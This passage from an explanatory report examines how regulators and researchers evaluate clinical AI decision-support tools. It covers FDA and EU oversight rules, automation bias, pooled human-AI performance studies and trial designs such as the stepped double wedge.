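This regulation requires evidence that clinicians do better with the tool than without it, but not that they do better than the tool alone. A product can therefore pass even if clinicians using it are less accurate than the tool by itself. A reader study also doesn't establish what will happen in practice. The FDA warns that clinical conditions are hard to duplicate in a laboratory, and the first generation of mammography software is an example.

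Triage software moves urgent scans to the front of the queue. According to RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence-based Software*, a chapter from a professional society for regulatory specialists, triage tools have to reach high sensitivity and specificity, whereas manufacturers generally use reader studies for detection and diagnosis tools.

Standalone testing makes some sense here because evaluators can calculate how the software changes the reading order without testing radiologists. Suppose 100 scans are waiting, ten of them urgent, and the software flags 15, including nine of the urgent ones. If radiologists read the flagged scans first, those nine move from about position 50 to position 8 on average, and the missed urgent scan moves back to about position 58. But the calculation assumes that radiologists read unflagged scans as carefully as before, and the experiments on automation bias give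 some reason to doubt that.

### The evidence behind authorised devices

The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices through 510(k) in 2025, according to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. Few authorised devices seem to have prospective evidence, meaning results from patients whom researchers enrolled and followed for the study. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker and colleagues, 2025) examined the public summaries of 903 devices. A little over half reported a clinical performance study, and about 8% of those studies were prospective and 2% randomised. These figures don't show how often clinicians took part, because reader studies usually use old images and would count as retrospective. In February 2026 RSNA told the FDA that prospective trials of such devices "remain relatively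 lacking".

### Software that the FDA doesn't review

Some decision support isn't legally a medical device at all. In 2016 Congress excluded software that meets four criteria, and the FDA explains how it interprets them in guidance that it revised on 6 January 2026 and reissued on 29 January. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists this version as final. To fall outside device review, software must:

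1. not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing
2. display or analyse medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines
3. support a health professional's decision or offer recommendations, without replacing or directing her judgment
4. let her review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she doesn't primarily rely on it.

The tools for retinal photographs, mammograms, chest X-rays and colonoscopy all fail the first criterion. A sepsis alert that uses only information from the patient's record can pass it, but *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by FDA staff (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), still lists such alerts as devices because they give a specific diagnosis and support an urgent decision. A chatbot that reads a written case and suggests several diagnoses is more likely to avoid review.

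The fourth criterion could still be a problem for a chatbot. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how well it performed in clinical studies. It also recommends that the output point out missing or unexpected patient information. A company that builds its product on another firm's language model may not know what data that model was trained on. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) criticises the revision for not addressing AI, although the FDA does include AI among the methods that developers should describe.

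### Automation bias, urgency and single answers

The FDA divides automation bias errors into errors of commission, where a clinician follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where she fails to act because nothing prompted her. It argues that the bias gets worse in urgent situations because people have too little time to consider other information. Software for urgent decisions therefore fails the fourth criterion and remains a device.

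The FDA's only citation for the effect of urgency is a 2004 paper from an aeronautics conference. The medical evidence is less clear. In the pathology experiment described earlier, a ten-second countdown didn't make automation bias more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case, and wrong recommendations still lowered their scores considerably. Urgency may well make over-reliance worse, but clinicians can also over-rely on recommendations when they have enough time.

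In the 2022 version, the FDA addressed urgency under the third criterion. Covington says moving it to the fourth changes little in practice, and that the FDA still hasn't explained which decisions count as time-critical.

The FDA's treatment of single recommendations changed more. In 2022 the agency reasoned that automation bias may be more likely when software gives one answer instead of a list (JD Supra, *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*), so software that gave a single answer failed the third criterion. The law firm Sidley (2022) objected that Congress had exempted software that makes recommendations and couldn't have considered automation bias disqualifying. It also warned that the limit might harm innovation.

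Under the 2026 guidance a single specific answer still fails the criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules. Its examples show where it draws the line:

| FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules | FDA still regulates as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart and circulation problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts them for the next 24 hours |
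| Recommends one antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Assigns patients with chronic low back pain to one type of care | Does so for acute back pain after an injury |
| Gives one diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values when alternatives are highly improbable | Gives a definitive diagnosis from images or waveforms |

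The National Law Review points out that the FDA hasn't said how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate. This is a problem because software that is wrong about a patient may also be wrong that the alternatives are unlikely. According to McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), the revision lets more products reach the market without prior FDA review.

There is a reasonable case for exempting software whose basis a clinician can check. Doctors have always used textbooks and colleagues' advice without a regulator's approval, and the exemption leaves the decision with someone trained to make it. But the fourth criterion is about whether clinicians can check a recommendation, and the experiments with planted errors show that they often don't, or that they check and still accept the wrong answer. The FDA says only that developers "may need" usability testing in some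 cases, so software can escape review because clinicians are supposed to catch its mistakes, without anyone having measured how many they catch.

### Human oversight in the European Union

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, a binding law, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Most diagnostic software counts as high-risk because European device law already requires an independent body to assess it. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, which the Act calls automation bias and mentions particularly for systems that give people information or recommendations for a decision.

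These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products with their own safety laws, including medical devices.

Article 14 requires that oversight be possible but doesn't require evidence that it works. A company could provide an override button, a warning about automation bias and a training course without knowing how many wrong outputs clinicians catch. Training in how to check a model's output didn't protect the physicians in Pakistan from its errors.

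A regulator that wanted evidence could ask for a test with planted errors. It might require, to use illustrative thresholds, that clinicians reject at least 80% of the wrong outputs and accept at least 90% of the right ones. The second condition matters because clinicians could meet the first by ignoring the tool.

Article 14 can't specify a reader study because it applies to many kinds of AI besides medical tools. Other parts of the Act require testing and risk management, and European device law separately requires a clinical evaluation, so a strict assessor could still ask how well clinicians perform with the tool. Oversight also has purposes other than accuracy, such as making sure that someone can switch off a faulty system. The IMDRF draft describes automation bias in almost the same words as the Act, but makes the manufacturer responsible for remaining aware of it and adjusting for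 it. The manufacturer seems better placed to do this, since it can measure over-reliance across many clinicians, while an individual clinician often doesn't learn that she has followed wrong advice.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight to fit the system's risks, autonomy and context, but it doesn't clearly require a clinician to look at every case. If an AI cleared some chest X-rays by itself, a hospital might argue that regular audits of a sample were enough.

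### What researchers are expected to report

Reporting guidelines list what researchers should include when they publish a study. They don't require anyone to run a study, and one that includes every listed item can still be poorly designed.

DECIDE-AI, from 2022, covers the early stage when clinicians first use a tool on real patients, usually on a small scale and before a large trial. An international group of experts agreed on 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. Researchers should report who the users were, how they were recruited, and what training or practice they had beforehand. They should also describe how the tool fits into the clinical workflow and report usability, learning curves, errors and risks to patients.

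DECIDE-AI also has an item on agreement between users and the tool. Because an agreement rate alone can mislead, the item calls for reporting why users departed from the recommendations and, where relevant, whether the recommendations changed their minds. Changes of mind are hard to identify unless users' answers were recorded before they saw the recommendations.

CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, adds 14 items to CONSORT, the standard guideline for reporting randomised trials. Researchers have to name the version of the software, which matters when a newer one replaces it, as happened with the software in the Swedish mammography trial. They should say what expertise users needed, whether people were involved in handling the input data, and how the output contributed to clinical decisions. They also have to explain what happened to poor-quality or missing input, such as ungradable images like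 those in the Thai clinics. Finally, they should report any analysis of the AI's errors, or explain why there wasn't one.

If researchers follow these items, readers can tell whether a result is likely to apply to their own hospital. For example, results from a trial whose users had weeks of coaching may not apply well to a clinic that switches the software on without coaching its staff.

### How much testing is too much

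In October 2025, the Australian company Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to exempt certain radiology tools for detection, diagnosis and triage from 510(k) review if the manufacturer already had clearance for a similar product. In exchange, manufacturers would accept extra conditions, including monitoring after release. The petition describes the American process as "burdensome and ill-suited" to AI, according to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, the company argues that the United States could be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033, while AI assists with only about 1% of the country's diagnostic radiology tasks, a low figure it blames on regulation.

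In the Swedish trial, AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. If that result held elsewhere, a programme that screens 100,000 women a year would find about 140 fewer cancers for each year it delayed using AI, though some of those cancers might never have caused harm. But Harrison.ai has a commercial interest in faster clearance, and regulation isn't the only possible reason for low use. Use of the older mammography software rose steeply after Medicare raised its payment for it, so payment may also affect use.

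The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* lists the agency's concerns, which include variable performance, false results and the limits of monitoring after release. Carey reports that the FDA also told the petitioner about one category of detection software in which, over several years, it had put every eventually successful application on hold, always partly because of problems with performance testing. Many of those manufacturers already had clearance for an earlier product. If that category is typical, a manufacturer's previous experience is a poor substitute for FDA review of its new product.

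The petition also claimed that radiologists would readily notice changes that made a tool less safe. The FDA answered that the software may contribute to a mistake before anyone knows the true diagnosis. In breast screening, for example, a radiologist often can't tell a correct warning from a false one without a biopsy. The experiments support the FDA here. Radiologists in the eye-tracking study missed many more cancers when the AI wrongly gave the all-clear, so they did not reliably notice its failures.

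Some options fall between full review and exemption. The FDA recommended predetermined change control plans, in which it approves a manufacturer's planned updates in advance. The American College of Radiology wanted any exemption to cover fewer manufacturers and devices and to ensure that users had suitable clinical qualifications, as AuntMinnie reports in *ACR sends FDA a wish list for AI device 510(k) exemption petition*.

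The burden also depends on which study a regulator asks for. A trial of interval cancers enrolled more than 100,000 women, and few companies could afford a trial that size for each new product. A test with planted errors might need only 50 clinicians to read eight cases each. It would give at least a rough estimate of how often clinicians follow the tool when it is wrong, and its cost should delay few useful products for long. It wouldn't show whether patients benefit, but monitoring after release could look for those effects if hospitals follow patients for long enough. A cancer that both the software and the radiologist missed may not be found for another year or two.

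## What the cases have in common and which study design shows what

Regulators mostly let manufacturers choose how to test clinicians with a tool, and the choice of study design affects the results. In the cases described so far, clinicians often did better with a tool than without it, but clinicians using a tool rarely did better than the tool alone. Reviews that combine many studies show whether this pattern holds more generally.

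### Pooled results

Vasey, Ursprung and colleagues reviewed 37 studies that compared clinicians with and without machine-learning support (*Association of Clinician Diagnostic Performance With Machine Learning–Based Decision Support Systems*, 2021). All the tools analysed images. The typical study had only four clinicians, and 44% of the cases they read had the disease in question.

The studies were too different to average, so Vasey and colleagues counted results. Of 107 results with a significance test, the measure rose with the tool in 54, fell in four, and showed no change or an unclear one in 49. Most of the measures were kinds of accuracy, but they also included reading time and recall rate, for which a rise isn't an improvement. In the six studies that used a realistic mix of patients and gave clinicians the information they would normally have, 16 of 20 results showed no difference.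 This is a reason for caution about the other 31 studies, although the six had few clinicians and may have been too small to detect a difference.

A larger analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in medicine and many other fields, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and people with the AI. The researchers expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.64 means the average person with AI does better than about 74% of people without it.

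| Comparison | Pooled *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI, against the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but not as well as whichever of the two was better alone. Results varied a great deal between experiments. The I² statistic, which estimates the share of this variation that reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, was 97.7% for the comparison with the better of the two and 93.8% for the comparison with people alone. The average of −0.23 is therefore not a reliable prediction of what a particular hospital will get from a particular tool.

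The relative skill of the person and the AI explains part of the variation. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier experiment that used the same kind of interface for different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%.

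Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. A rough check using the formula from the first section is consistent with this. If people's errors were independent of the AI's and people kept every answer on which they agreed with the AI, they settled about 86% of the disagreements correctly for birds but only 60% for hotel reviews. Following the AI every time would have settled 69% of the hotel disagreements correctly.

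Most of the medical cases also fit the pattern. In the 2024 trial, GPT-4 alone scored far higher than the physicians who used it, and ophthalmologists who were given a model's grades did about as well as the model. The rheumatology students who outperformed ChatGPT-4o are an exception.

The method slightly exaggerates the losses. When people and the AI are about equally good, the higher of the two measured scores is partly luck, so the combination is compared with a score that is a little too high. This probably can't explain a loss as large as 0.54, but it could account for some of the average of −0.23.

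The type of task significantly affected the pooled results, but displaying explanations or the AI's confidence did not. Experiments in which people chose from fixed options showed a loss (−0.27), while those in which they produced something, such as a text or an image, showed a gain (+0.19) that could be due to chance. A clinician who edits a report drafted by AI may therefore get different results from one who accepts or rejects a diagnosis.

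### Reviews limited to health care

Liu and colleagues combined 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (Qian, 2026) summarises their findings without giving effect sizes. AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but complementarity was less common than expected. Clinicians also did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other.

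This seems to contradict Vasey and colleagues, who found improvements more often when clinicians formed an opinion before seeing the tool's output. The two reviews may have compared different things, since reconsidering one's own answer is different from receiving a case from someone else. A second look can also raise accuracy even without the tool. The trial of GPT-4 as a diagnostic partner, which randomly assigned the order, found no clear overall difference.

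Two meta-analyses from 2026, one by Guoyong Wang and colleagues and one by Mingyang Chen and colleagues, cover clinicians who use language models. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Consilium* that assisted clinicians did better on average than unassisted ones on several measures of diagnosis. Effect sizes varied with the model, study design and type of case, and bias within studies and selective publication remained serious concerns. Eauchai, Otálora González and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Do Multimodal Vision-Language Models Enhance the Medical Diagnostic Process?* that physicians were more accurate with models that read both images and text, but that the evidence on those models working alone was conflicting.

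### From pooled losses to AI working alone

Perhaps a tool that is more accurate than clinicians should work without them if they lower its accuracy. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) summarises an article in *JAMA* in which Emanuel and colleagues predict this for five tasks, including taking a history, listing possible diagnoses and choosing tests. They rely partly on Vaccaro and colleagues' results, and also cite large gaps between models and doctors. In one simulated comparison, Google's AMIE chose appropriate treatment in 90% of cases and primary care physicians in 37%.

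The argument is serious, but the pooled experiments provide little evidence about handing cases over to AI. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems Vaccaro and colleagues studied. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, and their average gain was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87. Most of the medical comparisons used written or simulated cases, and their average scores can't show whether a clinician would have stopped the worst mistakes.

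Emanuel and colleagues make an exception for radiology, where they think AI and doctors work best together because AI alone hasn't reliably done better. The chest X-ray experiment gives this little support. Radiologists there gained nothing on average from seeing the AI's predictions, and dividing the cases looked more promising than sharing them. (Two of the four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care, according to epocrates.)

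### What each design can answer

The pooled analyses mix results from designs that answer different questions. The table compares seven of them.

| Design | Question it answers | What researchers assign | What it misses | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent evaluation | How accurate and how early is the tool on live patients? | Nothing; the tool runs with its output hidden | Whether staff would notice, believe or act on the output | Epic's first sepsis model, running unseen beside the second |
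| Reader study | Do clinicians read a fixed set of cases better with the tool? | The order of readings with and without the tool | Rare disease, workload and consequences for patients | 19 radiologists reading 120 old mammograms |
| Vignette trial | Do clinicians answer written cases better with the tool? | Clinicians | Collecting the facts, and what happens to patients | 50 American physicians with or without GPT-4 |
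| Planted-error experiment | How often do clinicians follow wrong advice? | Right or wrong advice on each case | How often the real tool is wrong | Doctors given two wrong diagnoses in eight X-ray cases |
| Before-and-after study | Did results change when the tool arrived? | Nothing | Anything else that changed at the same time | Four Polish colonoscopy centres |
| Stepped-wedge trial | Do results change as wards start using the tool? | Each ward's starting date | Changes over time that the analysis fails to remove | SCREEN, on 45 Saudi hospital wards |
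| Cluster-randomised trial | Do patients do better if their clinicians have the tool? | Clinicians, wards or clinics | Which part of the tool helped; small effects, unless the trial is very large | AI Consult in Kenya |

A stepped-wedge trial is one kind of cluster-randomised trial, but it has a separate row because its comparison depends on time.

The best study design depends on the question. A planted-error experiment with 50 doctors is better for studying over-reliance than a trial with 10,000 patients, but only the trial can show whether patients were better off. When a large trial finds no benefit, smaller studies can help explain why, for example by showing that clinicians ignored good advice.

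### Agreement with advice already seen

Hospitals don't need an experiment to measure how often clinicians' decisions match the tool's advice. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* (Ba Srada, Bawazir and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 102,059 online consultations in which the clinician's final diagnosis was on the AI's list 84.2% of the time and at the top of the list 60.9% of the time. The clinicians could see the list before they decided, so these figures should not be read as accuracy rates. Some of the matches must come from the AI being right, but others may come from clinicians choosing a plausible diagnosis from the list.

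The number can be badly misleading, as this invented example shows. A clinician who is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions is given one of two tools whose errors are independent of hers. When the tool contradicts her, she accepts the good tool's advice half the time and the poor tool's four fifths of the time, because the poor tool is more persuasive.

| | Good tool | Poor tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's accuracy | 90% | 60% |
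| Agreement before she sees the advice | 74% | 56% |
| Agreement after she sees it | 87% | 91% |
| Her accuracy after seeing it | 85% | 64% |

The clinician agrees more often with the poor tool, even though it has made her decisions much worse. An audit of agreement would therefore rank the poor tool above the better one.

Low agreement can also mislead, because an agreement rate doesn't show whether the AI or the physician was right when they disagreed. In another study that Ba Srada and colleagues review, an AI's first recommendations matched the physician's final ones in only 56.8% of 461 urgent care visits. Reviewers rated the AI's recommendations as optimal in 77.1% of visits and the physicians' in 67.1%. The AI's lead is doubtful, however, because the reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI and the study left out cases in which the AI had low confidence.

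The remedy is a reference answer from a source that doesn't depend on the clinician who saw the advice, such as a biopsy, a later test or a blinded panel. Hiding the advice in a random share of cases, as in the Madrid consultations, also shows how often clinicians would have agreed with it without seeing it.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, show that such a comparison can also be used to estimate how accuracy changes in the cases where seeing the advice changes the decision. Suppose showing the advice raises the share of decisions that match it from 70% to 82%, and raises accuracy from 80% to 83%. If seeing the advice never turns a matching decision into a non-matching one, it changes the decision in 12% of cases, and those cases account for the whole three-point gain. Accuracy in those cases therefore rises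 by 3 ÷ 12, or 25 percentage points. For yes-or-no decisions, this means that 62.5% of the changes are from wrong to right and 37.5% are from right to wrong. That share of harmful changes would be worth investigating, even though the tool improves average accuracy.

### Four effects of giving clinicians a tool

Most of these comparisons treat the effect of a tool as a single number. But a clinician using a tool for the first time doesn't know how it tends to behave, and after a year she may trust it too much, ignore it, or have learned when it fails. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a response to the pooled results of Vaccaro and colleagues, argues that experiments should include and test this kind of learning.

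Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that researchers could estimate separately. Each is an estimand, the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, and each compares two histories of use at the same point in time:

- The *global effect* compares clinicians who have had the tool all along with clinicians who have never had it.
- The *immediate effect* compares clinicians who get the tool for the first time now with clinicians who have never had it.
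- The *habituation effect* compares clinicians who have had the tool all along with clinicians who get it for the first time now.
- The *skilling effect* compares clinicians who had the tool until now and have just lost it with clinicians who have never had it. A negative value means deskilling, and a positive one means that clinicians learned something they can use without the tool.

Suppose that a hospital has four groups of similar clinicians and measures the accuracy of all of them in month 12. (The numbers are invented.)

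| Group in month 12 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never had the tool | 80% |
| Using it for the first time | 86% |
| Has used it since month 1 | 82% |
| Used it until month 11, now without it | 77% |

The immediate effect is 86 − 80 = +6 points, and the habituation effect is 82 − 86 = −4 points. Their sum is the global effect, 82 − 80 = +2 points. The skilling effect is 77 − 80 = −3 points.

A one-day experiment would show the gain of six points, and the hospital would be disappointed a year later. A long trial that compared only the first and third groups would show a gain of two points, and the hospital might conclude that the tool is weak. In fact, the tool helps a lot at first, and clinicians then lose most of the benefit. The hospital could try to reduce this loss, for example with refresher training or by showing advice only on cases where it helps most.

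If the effect were instead harmful at first and beneficial later, clinicians would need to practice on stored cases before using the tool on patients.

The four numbers don't show why an effect occurs. A habituation effect of −4 could mean that clinicians have stopped checking the advice or that they have stopped reading it. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing them. A planted-error test would also help, because clinicians who have stopped checking will accept more wrong advice, while those who have stopped reading will accept less advice, whether right or wrong.

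The hospital has to measure all four groups in the same month. If it compared month 12 with month 1, a new kind of patient or a staff shortage could look like habituation. The colonoscopy studies of deskilling in Poland and Norway had this problem.

### Why randomising each decision misstates the global effect

Many trials randomly decide for each patient whether the clinician has the tool, so the same clinician has it for some patients and not for others. This makes the comparison precise, because differences in skill between clinicians cancel out. But this design assumes that having the tool for earlier patients doesn't affect how a clinician works with later ones.

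Suppose each clinician in the invented hospital has the tool for a random half of her patients, and that half the exposure produces half the change in behaviour. With the tool, she would score about 84% (86% minus half of the four points lost to habituation). Without it, she would score about 78.5% (80% minus half of the three points of lost skill). The trial would show a benefit of 5.5 points, but the true global effect of adopting the tool is two points. Enrolling more patients would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

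The error can also go the other way. Wang and Baiocchi work out its size for three simple kinds of behaviour. In the first, automation bias grows, so that the more often clinicians have had the tool, the more likely they are to follow it. Let *a* be the tool's accuracy, *p* the share of decisions made with it, and *b* the rise in the chance of agreeing with the tool after long, constant use. In a long trial, clinicians have had the tool only a share *p* of the time, so the trial misses a further rise in agreement of (1 − *p*)*b*. Each extra agreement is right with probability *a* and wrong with probability 1 − *a*, so on balance it changes accuracy by 2*a* − 1. The trial's estimate is therefore off by

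−(1 − *p*) × (2*a* − 1) × *b*.

The table applies the three formulas to a tool that is right 90% of the time and is shown for half of all decisions, with *b* equal to 0.2. For alert fatigue, *b* is the largest possible fall in agreement.

| How behaviour changes with use | Error in a long trial | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians agree more with all advice (automation bias) | −(1 − *p*)(2*a* − 1)*b* | 8 points too low |
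| Clinicians agree less after each wrong recommendation (alert fatigue) | +(1 − *p*)(2*a* − 1)(1 − *a*)*b* | 0.8 points too high |
| Clinicians agree more with right advice and less with wrong advice (calibrated reliance) | −(1 − *p*)*b* | 10 points too low |

Growing automation bias makes the trial underestimate the benefit because the tool in this model is usually right. Following it more often therefore raises accuracy, and the trial captures only half of that rise. The model exaggerates the size of this underestimate because it assumes that clinicians agree with right and wrong advice equally often, whereas a competent clinician mostly disagrees when the question is hard or the tool is wrong. In the first section's example, the tool was right in 18 of every 26 disagreements, so an extra agreement would add about 0.38 to accuracy instead of 0.8, and the error would be closer to four points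 than eight. Wang and Baiocchi call their models stylised, and the direction of the error is more informative than its size.

In the Swedish mammography trial, the same 16 radiologists read for both groups. If working with the software changed how carefully they read the other mammograms, the trial's result includes that change. A large loss of skill seems unlikely, since they found five cancers per 1,000 women without AI, which is about the usual rate. But the trial had no radiologists who never used the software, so it can't rule out a smaller loss.

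Randomising clinicians avoids the problem only if those in the control group have never used the tool and don't learn from colleagues who have. Many control clinicians in the Kenyan trial had probably used it, so the trial may have compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who had just lost access to it.

### The stepped double wedge

To estimate all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a *stepped double wedge*. An ordinary stepped-wedge trial staggers the dates on which people start using a tool. Theirs also staggers the dates on which people stop, and keeps one group that always has the tool and another that never does. With three periods, it needs six groups of clinicians:

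| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Approximate share of clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | – | – | 22% |
| Always | Tool | Tool | Tool | 19% |
| Starts in period 2 | – | Tool | Tool | 16% |
| Starts in period 3 | – | – | Tool | 18% |
| Stops in period 2 | Tool | – | – | 11% |
| Stops in period 3 | Tool | Tool | – | 13% |

In period 3, comparing "always" with "never" gives the global effect, and comparing "starts in period 3" with "never" gives the immediate effect. Comparing "always" with "starts in period 3" gives the habituation effect, and comparing "stops in period 3" with "never" gives the skilling effect. In earlier periods, some groups also count toward another group. In period 2, for example, clinicians who will stop in period 3 still count as "always" because they have had the tool until then.

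The shares in the last column come from Wang and Baiocchi's formula for the *minimax* design, which minimizes the worst-case total error across the four effects.

This design needs a larger sample than a plain trial that randomises clinicians to have the tool or not. In a plain trial, every clinician contributes to the estimate of the global effect throughout. With the shares above, only about 73% do so in period 2 and 41% in period 3. To estimate the global effect in period 3 as precisely as a plain trial with two equal groups, a hospital would need about two and a half times as many clinicians. Each extra period divides the clinicians among two more groups.

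Wang and Baiocchi also used simulations to compare their double wedge design with randomising each decision, counting both bias and random error. Under growing automation bias, the double wedge came closer to the truth only with more than about 175 decision-makers when behaviour changed strongly (*b* = 0.2), 830 when moderately (0.1) and 3,700 when weakly (0.05). Under alert fatigue, it needed about 5,800 even when the change was strong. The Kenyan trial had 103 clinicians. The design is therefore not the best way for most hospitals acting alone to estimate the global effect, but it also measures habituation and skilling, which randomising each decision can't do without strong assumptions.

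The method also has practical obstacles. The records system has to switch the tool on and off for each clinician according to their schedule. If clinicians influence each other or compete for the same intensive care beds, researchers may have to randomise whole wards or hospitals, which needs an even larger trial. Some staff will object to losing a tool they like. The tool also has to stay the same throughout the trial, which rules out software that learns from its users or receives a major update halfway through.

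Few researchers have used any method to study how people's behaviour changes as they use a tool. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials from January 2023 to June 2026, 149 of them in medicine, and found that only 51 (18.6%) examined whether the effect changed with repeated use or lingered after the tool was gone. In the typical trial each person made 28 decisions, probably too few for habits to form. The count of 51 is approximate because an AI program searched for and screened the trials and extracted the information, which one researcher then checked. She corrected its answer to this question for 36 trials, mostly because it had missed that a trial did deal with repeated use.

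### Studies a hospital could run

A single hospital can't repeat every design for every tool, but it could answer the most important questions in stages and stop if an early result is bad.

1. **Run the tool silently for a few months.** Besides checking the tool's accuracy, the hospital should count the images or records that it can't process. It should also record clinicians' decisions over the same period, because this is the last chance to see how they work before the tool influences them. The clinics in Thailand would have learned about their ungradable photographs at this stage, before telling any patient to travel.

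2. **Test clinicians on stored cases, some with wrong advice.** Other cases should come with right advice or none, for comparison. If clinicians accept most of the wrong advice, the hospital can change the display or the training and test again before any patient is affected. It should use the tool's own mistakes from the silent period where possible, since those are the ones clinicians will meet.

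3. **Introduce the tool in random order.** Most hospitals can't switch on every ward at once anyway, so randomising the order costs little. Keeping a few wards without the tool until the end gives a comparison that doesn't depend entirely on adjusting for time. The main outcome should be something that the tool could plausibly change and that someone can verify, such as whether patients with confirmed sepsis got antibiotics within an hour. One hospital will rarely have enough patients to detect a difference in deaths, but several using the same protocol could combine their data.

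4. **Keep measuring after adoption.** Clinicians could read a set of stored cases without the tool before it arrives and a comparable set each year afterwards. Detecting a fall from 80% to 77% would take roughly 2,900 readings in each round, or nearly 100 from each of 30 clinicians, so a small department could only detect a larger loss. The hospital could also hide the tool's output for a random few patients if a delay wouldn't endanger them. In the invented hospital this would show a gap of five points (82% against 77%), which measures how much clinicians now depend on the tool. It would be a mistake to report those five points as the benefit of having adopted it.

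5. **Run each major update silently before switching to it.** If the new version makes different mistakes, clinicians' knowledge of the old one may mislead them, and the test with wrong advice is worth repeating.

These records would also help a hospital decide whether the tool could handle some cases alone. The hospital could follow up every case that the tool would have cleared with high confidence, including those where the clinician agreed. Suppose clinicians corrected none of the tool's answers in 3,000 such cases and follow-up found no serious misses. The true rate of serious misses could still be as high as one in 1,000, and the hospital would have to decide whether that is acceptable, given what else clinicians could do with the time. If clinicians had instead corrected several dangerous errors, the hospital would know that having them read those cases was worth the effort.
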